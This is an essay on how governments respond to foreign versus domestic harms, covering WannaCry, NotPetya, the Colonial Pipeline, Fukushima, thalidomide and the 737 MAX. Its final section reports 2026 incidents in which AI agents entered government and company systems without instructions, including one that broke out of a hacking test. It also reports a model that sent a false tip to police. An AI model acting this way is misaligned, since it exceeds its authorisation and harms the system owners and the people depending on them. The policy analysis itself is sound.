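On Friday 12 May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, locking their files and demanding a ransom. It badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS), though the NHS was not a specific target. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services. It locked 34 trusts out of devices, and the other 46 reported disruption, many because they had switched off their own systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated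 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March. NHS Digital, which advised trusts on computer security, alerted them to it on 17 March and again in late April. *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), by the health system's chief information officer, says the second alert followed a tip from the telecoms company BT about a specific threat. None of the 80 affected trusts had installed the patch.

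The trusts that ignored those alerts had failed to act on a domestic agency's warning about their own computers. They were not discounting a harm abroad, because officials knew of no such harm yet. Rob Shaw of NHS Digital told MPs that the flaw was known but that nobody had exploited it, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018).

The NHS had not learned much from attacks at home either. In October 2016 ransomware forced the Northern Lincolnshire and Goole trust to cancel 2,800 appointments. WannaCry infected the same trust seven months later, as well as Barts in London, which had suffered a different attack in January 2017. Two trusts are a small sample, but they are evidence against the idea that organisations prepare once they have been hurt. The health department had also received two reports on the danger in July 2016 and published its formal response only in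 July 2017. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before WannaCry, and all of them had failed. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018), called WannaCry a "wake-up call", although the NHS had already had these earlier attacks and warnings.

### What a warning could have changed

The harm abroad came only a few hours before the harm in Britain. Ransom messages appeared on screens at the Madrid headquarters of Telefónica, a telecoms company, at 10 a.m. Spanish time (9 a.m. in Britain), according to a Spanish account published by the security company ESET. Telefónica told employees to shut down their equipment at once, according to INCIBE's *Telefónica affected by ransomware* (2017). Spain's national response team announced a massive attack on Spanish institutions, and IBTimes UK's *Telefónica hack* reported official Spanish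 confirmation of the attack in English.

The first English trusts reported problems in the late morning. NHS England's emergency team heard about them at 1:06 p.m. and declared a major incident at 4 p.m. NHS Digital sent its first bulletin to the whole NHS at 4:55 p.m., almost eight hours after the attack appeared in Madrid.

| Date (British time) | What the NHS knew or could have known | What it could still have done |
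|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Windows had a serious flaw, and a patch existed | Test and install the patch; isolate machines too old to take it |
| Late April | BT had reported a specific threat | Patch the most important computers; check every firewall |
| 12 May, from 9 a.m. | Attackers had hit Telefónica | Tighten firewalls; disconnect unpatched machines |
| 12 May, from 1 p.m. | Several English trusts were under attack | Limit the damage and redirect patients |

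Two or three hours would not have been enough to patch a hospital. Smart had previously run computing at the Royal Free in London, which had more than 10,000 computers and other devices, and he told MPs that an update can interfere with clinical systems. The trusts had good reason to test a patch first, but they had two months to do so.

Even a few hours' warning could have been useful. The National Audit Office found that trusts could have guarded against infection by managing their firewalls, whether or not they had installed the patch. The trusts that shut down email and other systems acted on their own initiative because central advice came too late. Shutting down may have protected some of them, but with earlier advice they might have known which systems they could safely leave running.

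But early advice from Spain would have been partly wrong. The University of Barcelona's *Massive ransomware attack in Spanish institutions* (2017), which passed on the national team's announcement, warned people against opening suspicious email attachments. Smart's review later concluded that the attack probably did not get in by email.

The NHS moved much faster once it was attacked itself. Before 12 May, nobody had a formal way to check whether trusts had followed an alert. That day, NHS England told trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch or dealt with the attack. By Sunday evening, 44% of family doctors' practices had installed the necessary patches. These practices have simpler systems than hospitals, but the speed suggests much of the earlier delay was not technical.

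Part of the trouble was that NHS Digital, which issued the warning, could advise trusts but not give them orders. Two other bodies, the Care Quality Commission and NHS Improvement, could order trusts to improve, but computer security was not their main concern. This only partly fits the routing explanation, because each trust had received the alerts and was responsible for its own computers. NHS Digital thought trusts had generally failed to see cyber security as a risk to patients and had overestimated their readiness, which is complacency rather than discounting.

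### NotPetya, six weeks later

In late June 2017 another attack, NotPetya, began in Ukraine and spread to multinational companies, costing them billions of dollars. It exploited the same weaknesses as WannaCry. Smart told the committee that some companies lost all their computer systems and had to rebuild them from nothing.

The NHS escaped NotPetya, and Shaw credited the repairs it had made after WannaCry. If he was right, measures available in March worked in June, and the main change in between was that WannaCry had hit the NHS. But officials have an interest in crediting their own repairs, and the NHS was less exposed to NotPetya, which mostly reached foreign companies through their business in Ukraine. The improvement was also narrow. By February 2018 NHS Digital had assessed 200 trusts against its wider security standard, and all had failed, although Shaw called the standard "quite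 a high bar".

The companies that NotPetya damaged in June had less excuse than the NHS had when WannaCry hit it in May. WannaCry had also stopped production at Renault and Nissan factories and affected FedEx, so by June any large company could see that the flaw both attacks used was dangerous. Installing the patch would have helped, although NotPetya could also spread to some patched computers.

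In February 2018, the British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya cyber attack. Naming an attacker may discourage the next attack, but it doesn't fix vulnerable computers at home.

### Blackouts in Ukraine and a fuel shortage in America

After the attacks on Ukraine's power grid, the United States had years to prepare. On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power at three regional distribution companies, affecting about 225,000 customers (Tripwire, 2016). American officials had good reason to think the danger applied at home. ICS-CERT, their response team for industrial computer systems, had been warning American operators about the same family of malware since October 2014 (*Ongoing Sophisticated Malware Campaign Compromising ICS (Update E)*, 2014).

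American officials responded to the blackout in Ukraine. ICS-CERT interviewed the affected Ukrainian companies, sent American operators a restricted alert on 12 February 2016 and published *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) on 25 February. Officials also briefed infrastructure companies. According to *DHS Warning about Ukrainian Electric Grid Attack* (Atienza, 2016), they said such attacks were hard to detect and recover from, and that there was no evidence yet of similar attacks in the United States.

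A second attack, in December 2016, cut power in Kyiv for about an hour, according to iGuRu's *ESET*. The American government issued its alert, US-CERT's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017), on 12 June 2017, after two security companies had published their analyses. These alerts gave operators information and advice but did not require them to act.

In May 2021 a ransomware attack led to the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, the main US pipeline for petrol and other refined fuels. It normally delivered more than 100 million gallons a day and was down for nearly a week. Prices jumped, drivers panic-bought fuel and some regions ran short, according to S&P Global's *Pipeline operators must start reporting cyberattacks to government* (2021).

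Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees the security of pipelines as well as airports, issued a binding directive. Operators of critical pipelines had to report incidents within 12 hours, have a security coordinator on call at all times, and compare their defences with the TSA's guidelines, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The directive covered the 100 most critical operators, JD Supra reported. A second directive in July required specific protections against intrusion, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

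### Was the difference the border?

The government issued advice after cyber attacks caused two blackouts abroad, and orders after an attack led to one shutdown at home. This looks like giving less weight to harm because it happened abroad, but the attacks also differed in the industry they hit, the powers regulators had and the damage they did.

The American power grid already had mandatory security rules, while pipelines had only voluntary guidelines, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) points out. So after the Ukrainian blackout, the government had less to add for the industry most like the one attacked. A pressure group, Resilient Societies, still thought the grid rules were too weak and cited the ICS-CERT alert in a petition for new ones. The federal energy regulator declined its main request but ordered wider incident reporting in 2018, so the warning from Ukraine may have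 had some effect on binding rules. That the attack hit a power grid is a weaker excuse for leaving pipelines with voluntary guidelines, because pipelines also depend on industrial control systems and officials had briefed infrastructure companies in general about the blackout.

Lack of legal power explains even less, because the TSA had been able to issue stricter pipeline rules for years, according to FCW's *After Colonial attack, TSA issues new cyber regs for pipelines* (2021). The speed of the 2021 order did depend on the emergency, since TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) relied on a law that lets the agency skip public comment when it must act immediately to protect transport. A blackout in Ukraine would hardly have met that test, but the agency had five years to make rules through the ordinary process.

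A more serious objection is that the attacks differed in scale as well as distance. A week without the country's main fuel pipeline did far more damage to Americans than a short blackout in western Ukraine could have suggested. Under the cost rule, it was evidence of a larger possible loss, L. A smaller attack in the United States before 2021 helps separate scale from distance. In February 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed that ransomware had forced a natural gas facility to shut down for about two days. CISA issued an alert, but the pipeline guidelines remained voluntary for another 15 months. The government had responded to a small harm at home, in the industry it later regulated, much as it had to the harm in Ukraine.

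This is only one case, but it suggests that the size of the Colonial shutdown mattered more than its location. Attention probably mattered too. Members of Congress repeatedly complained that Colonial had seemed reluctant to contact CISA, and critics attacked the TSA's voluntary approach. Birkland's focusing events work by drawing this kind of attention, but a blackout in Ukraine gave few American politicians a reason to ask about pipelines. The electoral explanation fits the case less well because it predicts help for victims after the first harm at home rather than a rush to prevent another.

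The government's earlier inaction was still unreasonable. The first directive mainly required operators to name a coordinator, report attacks and check their own defences. These measures cost little enough to be worthwhile even if an attack was unlikely, and officials knew in 2016 that hackers could interrupt energy supplies. The government seems to have given too little weight to small harms at home as well as abroad.

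### Reporting duties in late 2026

The Colonial shutdown also helped bring about a broader law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the shutdown and the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders entered American agencies through a supplier's software, persuaded Congress that voluntary reporting was not enough. The act will require companies that run essential services to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

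In early November 2026, companies still did not have to report cyber incidents under CIRCIA. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA had missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which had been under White House review since 1 October. Many commenters on the draft wanted it to cover fewer companies and demand less of them. A narrow order for 100 pipeline operators took three weeks, while the reporting rule, which covers many industries, has taken more than four years. Even a large harm at home evidently puts less pressure on governments to act when the remedy burdens many people.

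The United States has many cyber incident reporting requirements, but they are poorly coordinated. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a government count of 22 federal agencies with such requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form. The White House says it has worked to fit the new CIRCIA rule into the existing ones, according to *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (Federal News Network, 2026). Federal contractors that handle sensitive information will soon have their own 72-hour reporting requirement, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

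The European Union is further ahead. Its NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Under a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers were due to begin reporting in September 2026 any flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. These reports are especially relevant to common exposure because they name the product, so other countries know what to look for.

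Healey argues that governments should first decide what they want to do with reports and set deadlines to match. For example, if Telefónica had reported the WannaCry attack 24 hours after it appeared, the report would have arrived on Saturday morning, when many English hospitals were already in trouble and a security researcher had stopped the attack from locking more devices. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on Monday. Even India's six-hour rule, which Healey calls especially onerous, would have allowed Telefónica to wait until 3 p.m. on Friday, British time. Any of these deadlines would have been early enough to help companies prepare for NotPetya, but by then nobody needed a report to know about the flaw it used.

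## Foreign harms that did change policy at home

Governments mostly waited when the harm abroad was a virus, a bank failure or a cyber attack, but foreign harms have sometimes changed policy in countries they hardly affected. In 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan. The United States rewrote its drug law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of birth defects, nearly all of them abroad. It also grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

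### Germany after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. German chancellor Angela Merkel first told reporters that Germany's plants faced no threat from such a serious earthquake or tidal wave. On 14 March her government announced a three-month safety review and suspended the seven oldest plants. Merkel now said that if a country with Japan's high standards could not prevent such an accident, there were consequences for Germany too. *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016) contrasts the two statements.

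The permanent decision took less than five months. A government-convened ethics commission concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade, and on 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to do so by the end of 2022. The law took effect on 6 August, and eight plants never restarted, according to *After Fukushima*, a chronology from BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. Clean Energy Wire's *Looking back* reports that even the Left Party objected only because it wanted a faster exit. Energy companies sued, and nearly ten years later they and the government agreed on €2.4 billion in damages, according to DW.

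Germany could move this fast because it had been arguing about nuclear power since the 1970s. By 1975, more than fifty citizens' groups had formed to oppose a reactor planned at Wyhl, near the French border, according to openDemocracy. A 2002 law banned new plants and limited existing ones to an average life of 32 years. Merkel's coalition extended those lives by about 12 years on average in December 2010, so after Fukushima it mainly had to cancel an amendment it had passed three months earlier. Most voters had never wanted the extension. In a February 2011 poll reported by the University of Texas at Austin (2014), 76% of Germans were somewhat or strongly opposed to nuclear power.

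Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed for almost six decades, was also due to hold an election on 27 March. The day after the earthquake, 60,000 people formed a human chain from Stuttgart, the state capital, to a nuclear plant about 45 kilometres away (Neumann, 2011, *How the Greens took Baden-Württemberg*). The organisers had planned it before the accident. Merkel's party lost the state to a coalition led by the Greens, and Baetz (2011), in *German Chancellor Angela Merkel Suffers Historic Defeat*, reported that all parties thought Japan's crisis had overshadowed the vote. Merkel may have suspended the old plants partly to save the state. But she didn't reverse course after losing it, and the permanent law came three months later.

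Germany's Reactor Safety Commission judged German plants much safer than Japan's and recommended no major shift in policy. If the only cause that matters is a huge tsunami, *k* in Bayes' rule is close to 1 for Germany. The ethics commission was considering a broader cause, the failure of assumptions behind safety assessments, such as the maximum height of a wave. Events in Japan had proved one such assumption wrong, and German assessments might be wrong about something else. That is a fair reason to raise the estimate of Germany's risk somewhat, though it doesn't settle whether closing every plant was worth the cost.

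### Countries that kept their reactors

*Climate policies after Fukushima* found that debate in Britain was muted and that its energy policy essentially did not change. The United States and France reviewed the safety of their reactors but kept relying on them. Hoffman and Durlak found in official reports that American and French officials attributed the Fukushima accident to an extreme natural event that was unlikely at home. The American task force reached this conclusion even though it had found weaknesses in American plants similar to those in Japan, including out-of-date hazard studies.

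This looks like differencing, but the German engineers argued in much the same way, so differencing cannot explain why Germany acted and the others did not. A phase-out is also a poor measure of how seriously a government took the accident, because a government that strengthens its reactors and keeps them running may have weighed the evidence better than one that closes them.

Newspapers in the two countries differed more than engineers did. Hoffman and Durlak cite a count of 211 stories in German papers about what Fukushima meant for German plants, against 50 in French papers about French plants. Under the limited-attention explanation, a dramatic disaster should lead even countries with little exposure to the same danger to act. Germany did act, but French readers heard about the same disaster, so drama alone was not enough. German journalists also had a domestic dispute to connect it to.

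In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion from 12 established democracies. They followed news agency reports, opinion surveys, legislation and newspaper editorials for two years after the accident. Policy change seemed more likely where opponents of nuclear power mobilised intensely, most of the public agreed with them, and major political allies backed them. Opponents mobilised more where they could build on an existing debate and existing organisations. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as hypotheses drawn from the 12 countries, so evidence from the same countries cannot confirm them.

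Larger comparisons are harder to interpret. *Radioactive reversal* (2017), a University of Delaware dissertation, examined whether policy change in 49 countries was related to regime type, energy security, trade, concern about climate change and public acceptance. It then looked closely at Russia, Germany and Canada, which had each responded differently. A statistical comparison of 90 countries found that those where citizens had a stronger voice in government were less likely to change their nuclear programmes, while open media and political stability were linked to change. A strong public voice and open media usually go together, so these opposite results are odd and may depend on how the researchers measured each factor. All these comparisons emphasise politics and economics rather than how closely a country's reactors resembled Japan's.

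### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Thalidomide was sold in more than 40 countries, often for morning sickness, and caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects. The United States had about 17 cases, according to the historian John Swann in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. In about seven of those cases, the parents had brought the drug from abroad.

The United States escaped largely because of Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, and she sent the application back because its evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research. In early 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug had been linked to nerve damage. Her earlier research had dealt with how drugs reach the fetus, so she then asked the company to show that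 thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Doctors in Germany and Australia connected the drug to birth defects only late that year.

Kelsey acted on a foreign report of a lesser harm months before anyone understood the greater one. She is probably the best counterexample to the claim that officials discount harms abroad. The law made this easier, because the company had to prove its drug safe and she only had to keep refusing. The company still complained to her superiors.

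Congress behaved differently. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of high prices, but the industry, the American Medical Association and members of his own party opposed his bill. In the spring of 1962 Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had seen affected babies in Europe, told the FDA and then Congress about them. A couple of news reports followed, and then the coverage stopped.

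In July Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which ran it on the front page. In August President Kennedy warned Americans that they might still have the drug at home, because the company had given it to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients. Both houses passed the law unanimously on 2 October.

Harm to thousands of children abroad had done little to advance the bill, but a narrow escape at home got it passed within three months. This is imperfect evidence of discounting foreign harms, because the escape also revealed new information: a company had distributed an unapproved drug to as many as 20,000 Americans, and the FDA had not known how widely.

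The law only partly addressed what had gone wrong. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* says that the agency drafted some provisions specifically to prevent another thalidomide. The new law required the FDA's approval before a company could sell a drug, whereas the old one allowed the sale if the agency failed to act within 60 days. But the most famous provision, which came from Kefauver's hearings and required companies to prove that a drug works, would not have kept thalidomide out, since thalidomide seemed to work well as a sedative.

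### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to such a fault. The directive didn't mention MCAS. Boeing started to redesign the software, and airlines kept flying the 737 MAX.

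In December the FAA estimated that without a redesign there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff regard the decision to keep the planes flying as a gamble with public safety.

The figure covers 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, which works out to about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. The few hundred aircraft then in use would have accumulated roughly 200 aircraft-years before July 2019, when the FAA expected the fix. On the FAA's own assumptions, the chance of another crash before then was only about 2%.

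The problem was the FAA's assumption that 99 in 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS misfired. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. If ten in 100 pilots had failed to respond correctly, instead of one, the chance of another crash would have been about 20%.

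Some Americans did treat the crashes as a foreign problem. In February 2019 FAA officials told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air accident was a "one-off" and mostly blamed the pilots. After the second crash Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, said that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the situation successfully, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves (R-MO), Graves (R-LA) Statements from Hearing on Status*. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, disagreed. Eno Center for Transportation's *House Panel Lets Pilots, Airlines Discuss 737 MAX* quotes him as saying that other crews were unlikely to have performed very differently, a view the simulator test supports.

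Still, the FAA might not have reacted any faster if the first crash had been in Ohio. In 2013 it grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, only after a second battery fire. It hadn't done so after the first, in Boston, although it had little time to act because the second followed within days. Like the FAA, China didn't ground its 737 MAX aircraft after the Lion Air crash.

The second Boeing 737 MAX 8 crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded its 96 aircraft the next day and Indonesia followed, as Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019) reported. The South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* reported that Chinese officials and pilots complained that Boeing and the FAA had been evasive about safety for months. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, though its regulator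 denied that this influenced the grounding.

The FAA declared the aircraft airworthy on 11 March and said the next evening that it had no basis for grounding it. On 13 March Boeing showed the agency evidence that the two flights had followed similar paths, and evidence from the wreckage that MCAS could have been active. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon.

Waiting for those data was defensible if the second crash might have had an unrelated cause. But on the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another MCAS crash so soon was only about 1%, so even suspecting one was a strong reason to doubt those assumptions. So many countries had acted by 13 March that the FAA may also have been following them, much as governments copied one another's COVID-19 measures. The United States acted before any 737 MAX had crashed at home.

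### What these cases have in common

| | In use at home | Who already wanted change | Who could act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German phase-out, 2011 | 17 reactors | The Greens and the anti-nuclear movement | Government and parliament | Restore the 2002 plan |
| US drug law, 1962 | Thalidomide, in a trial | Kefauver and his allies | Congress | Amend an existing bill |
| US grounding of the 737 MAX, 2019 | 74 aircraft | Pilots wanted answers about MCAS; foreign regulators had grounded the aircraft | The FAA | Keep the aircraft on the ground |

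In all three cases, the product or technology that had failed abroad was in use at home, an authority had the power to act, and the remedy was simple or already drafted. These conditions are not enough to guarantee a policy change, because all of them held for the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash. They also largely held for American pipelines after the blackouts in Ukraine, when the TSA had the power to order cheap protections but did not.

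In both of those cases, no one was strong enough to push the authority into acting. After the Ethiopian crash, foreign regulators put that pressure on the FAA. Kelsey needed none, perhaps because the law let her protect the public by withholding approval, whereas the FAA had to ground planes already in service. But these are a handful of cases, chosen mostly because policy changed, so the pattern is only a reasonable guess.

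### Learning or opportunity

The historian Uekoetter (2012) rejects the idea that Fukushima ended nuclear power in Germany, because the industry had already been in decline for more than three decades. One could go further and say that governments learn nothing from foreign disasters, which only give people who already wanted a policy their chance to get it. Kefauver's leak fits this reading well. Advocates evidently use domestic disasters in the same way. An earlier American drug law passed in 1938 after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed people at home, and the deaths revived bills that were stuck in Congress.

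If officials are learning, some opponents of a measure should change their minds when the evidence changes, even without pressure from voters. The remedy should also fit the cause of the harm, and the countries most exposed to that cause should do the most. If advocates are merely using the disaster as an opportunity, the response should depend on how well organised they are, and the new law should contain what they wanted beforehand.

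*Do we need disasters to adopt more environmental policies* studied 34 OECD countries from 1980 to 2015 and found that they had more renewable energy policies in force after nuclear accidents, with the effect fading after about seven years. A lesson about reactor safety should last longer than that, so the accidents seem to have served more as an opportunity to adopt policies. But the study counts policies without measuring their size, and the effect may also have faded because governments that had just adopted several policies had fewer left to adopt.

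By these tests, the grounding of the 737 MAX looks most like learning. The FAA had defended the aircraft for months, changed its mind within hours of seeing new data, and chose a remedy that addressed the danger directly. The German phase-out looks more like opportunity, because it restored an old plan and went against the engineers' advice, though Merkel may sincerely have changed her mind. The drug law was a mixture of the two, because it combined new controls on approval and drug trials with a requirement that Kefauver's hearings had already produced.

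Preparation can still be useful when advocates use a foreign harm to advance an existing campaign. The United States tightened control of drug trials in 1962, whether or not any senator had changed his mind about the danger. But a government that depends on advocates will prepare for the foreign harms that suit their campaigns, and may ignore others that are just as informative.

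## How governments reacted to the AI incidents of 2026

When the OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's health statistics portal in June 2026, nobody in Australia noticed. The government found out in September, when the company wrote to tell it, and by November it had promised a new regulator and a law. The damage was small compared with that of a pandemic or a bank run, but many of the emails between officials are now public, so we can see who knew what on which day. This makes the case a good first test of whether AI harms resemble those earlier crises.

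### Ninety-seven days

The portal publishes figures on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the scheme. On 23 November the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) built a timeline from them.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, Australian eastern time, it tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then tried the Medicare portal and succeeded. Most reports date the breach to 18 June, the date in the United States at the time. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records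 or other personal information.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare portal incident by 12 August. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), it was reviewing old training and test runs because its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, the same day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

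| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody, until OpenAI's review found the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | OpenAI and a growing number of officials |

OpenAI may have found the breach shortly before 12 August, so the first figure is a maximum and the second a minimum. In either case, 83 of the 97 days passed before the government received anything in writing. A rule requiring companies to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it would have brought the email on about 15 August, 26 days sooner, but would not have shortened the first 54 days.

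Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone about the breach. He said it had since learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met in California in early September, about three weeks after the company recorded it.

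The 14 days inside government fit the routing explanation quite well. The security staff who opened the email treated it as a report of a website flaw and began checking and fixing the flaw, which was their job. Other offices were responsible for responding to the fact that an AI company's agent had entered a government system without anyone telling it to, and those offices heard late. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's later *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but that nobody had designed them for an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the original email had offered a briefing.

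### A regulator and a law

On the day of the announcement, the government published PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of reporting rules, information sharing and the adequacy of existing offences. It also set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime, as Kobie reported. OpenAI apologised five days later and announced its own Australian taskforce, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

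On 10 November Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. He promised an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, and legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six duties that the government may place on AI companies, including notifying it rapidly of incidents and letting outsiders evaluate their models. The recommendations are more tentative. Under one, the government would "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Under another, departments would explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the portal, and Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws.

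Australia was already moving toward new AI rules before the breach, so the breach explains only part of its response. In April the Australian Government (2026) still described its approach as building on existing laws. By July it had created an Office of AI to oversee the design of national standards. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), reported that the government had been escalating its rhetoric before the breach became public and was preparing AI laws to start in 2027. The new law is therefore somewhat like the German phase-out, in that the harm sped up or toughened something politicians were already working on. The breach probably did lead the government to add the regulator, which the Associated Press described as a response to it in The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026), and it made the case for mandatory reporting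 much stronger.

The reaction was larger than the harm alone would explain. Albanese himself called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy. But Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, reports that Medicare is one of Australia's most prized institutions and that the story dominated the news. He also cites a June Lowy Institute poll in which 64% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Because the incident involved a service everybody uses, people paid attention when ministers promoted a policy that much of the public already wanted.

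### What the Hugging Face breach could have taught Australia

In July it became known that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was internally testing its models' hacking abilities and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

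For Australia this looks at first like an ordinary foreign warning, two months ahead of the news about Medicare. But the agent had entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, before the Hugging Face breach was public. No reaction in July, however quick, could have prevented it. The order in which the public heard of that year's incidents was quite different from the order in which they happened:

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned |
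|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model files forms with the US State Department | May and August | October |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | June | September |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | July | July |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | October |

An AI model first acted on an American government site without instructions about a month before the Australian case, but the news came out only in October, so it gave Australia no warning. In September, White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* could therefore reasonably describe the Australian case as the first publicly disclosed one of its kind.

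Australia could still have used the July news to find out sooner, by asking OpenAI and its competitors whether their agents had touched any Australian government system and giving them a monitored address for the answer. If this had cost A$50,000 in staff time, and learning of an open flaw a month earlier would have avoided half of a possible A$50 million loss, then by the cost rule it would have been worth doing if the chance of such a loss was above 0.2%. OpenAI might have stalled, since it wanted to finish its investigation first. But on 10 September it was still writing to an inbox meant for the general public, which the agency was still reading only once a day.

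Australian officials were paying attention to AI. Days after the breach, and without knowing of it, the Australian Signals Directorate co-signed a joint warning about AI-powered attacks, which Insurance Business reported on 23 June in *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026). According to Cyber Daily, the agencies' advice included closing unneeded access paths, patching faster and dealing with old systems. The Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) gave fuller guidance on 6 July. One of its first recommendations was that organisations make a named executive responsible for the risks from malicious people using AI and from the organisation's own use of it. The Medicare agent fit neither category because it belonged to an outsider who meant no harm.

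Much of that advice would still have helped, because a website with fewer flaws is harder for any attacker to enter. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Two years earlier, the national auditor had found Services Australia's own arrangements for managing cyber incidents only partly effective, as GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported. The audit mainly covered recovery from a major attack, so it would not have predicted this one, but it suggests that the agency's weaknesses did not come from dismissing foreign evidence.

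Australia did little about the Hugging Face breach and much more about the Medicare incident, but some of that difference was reasonable and not a matter of discounting harm abroad. In July, an Australian official could have pointed out that the Hugging Face breach came out of a hacking test and hit a technology company, whereas the Medicare agent broke into a government site while doing ordinary research. The Medicare incident is more worrying because people routinely use agents for ordinary research. It also exposed a flaw in an Australian government website and a company's four-week delay in reporting it.

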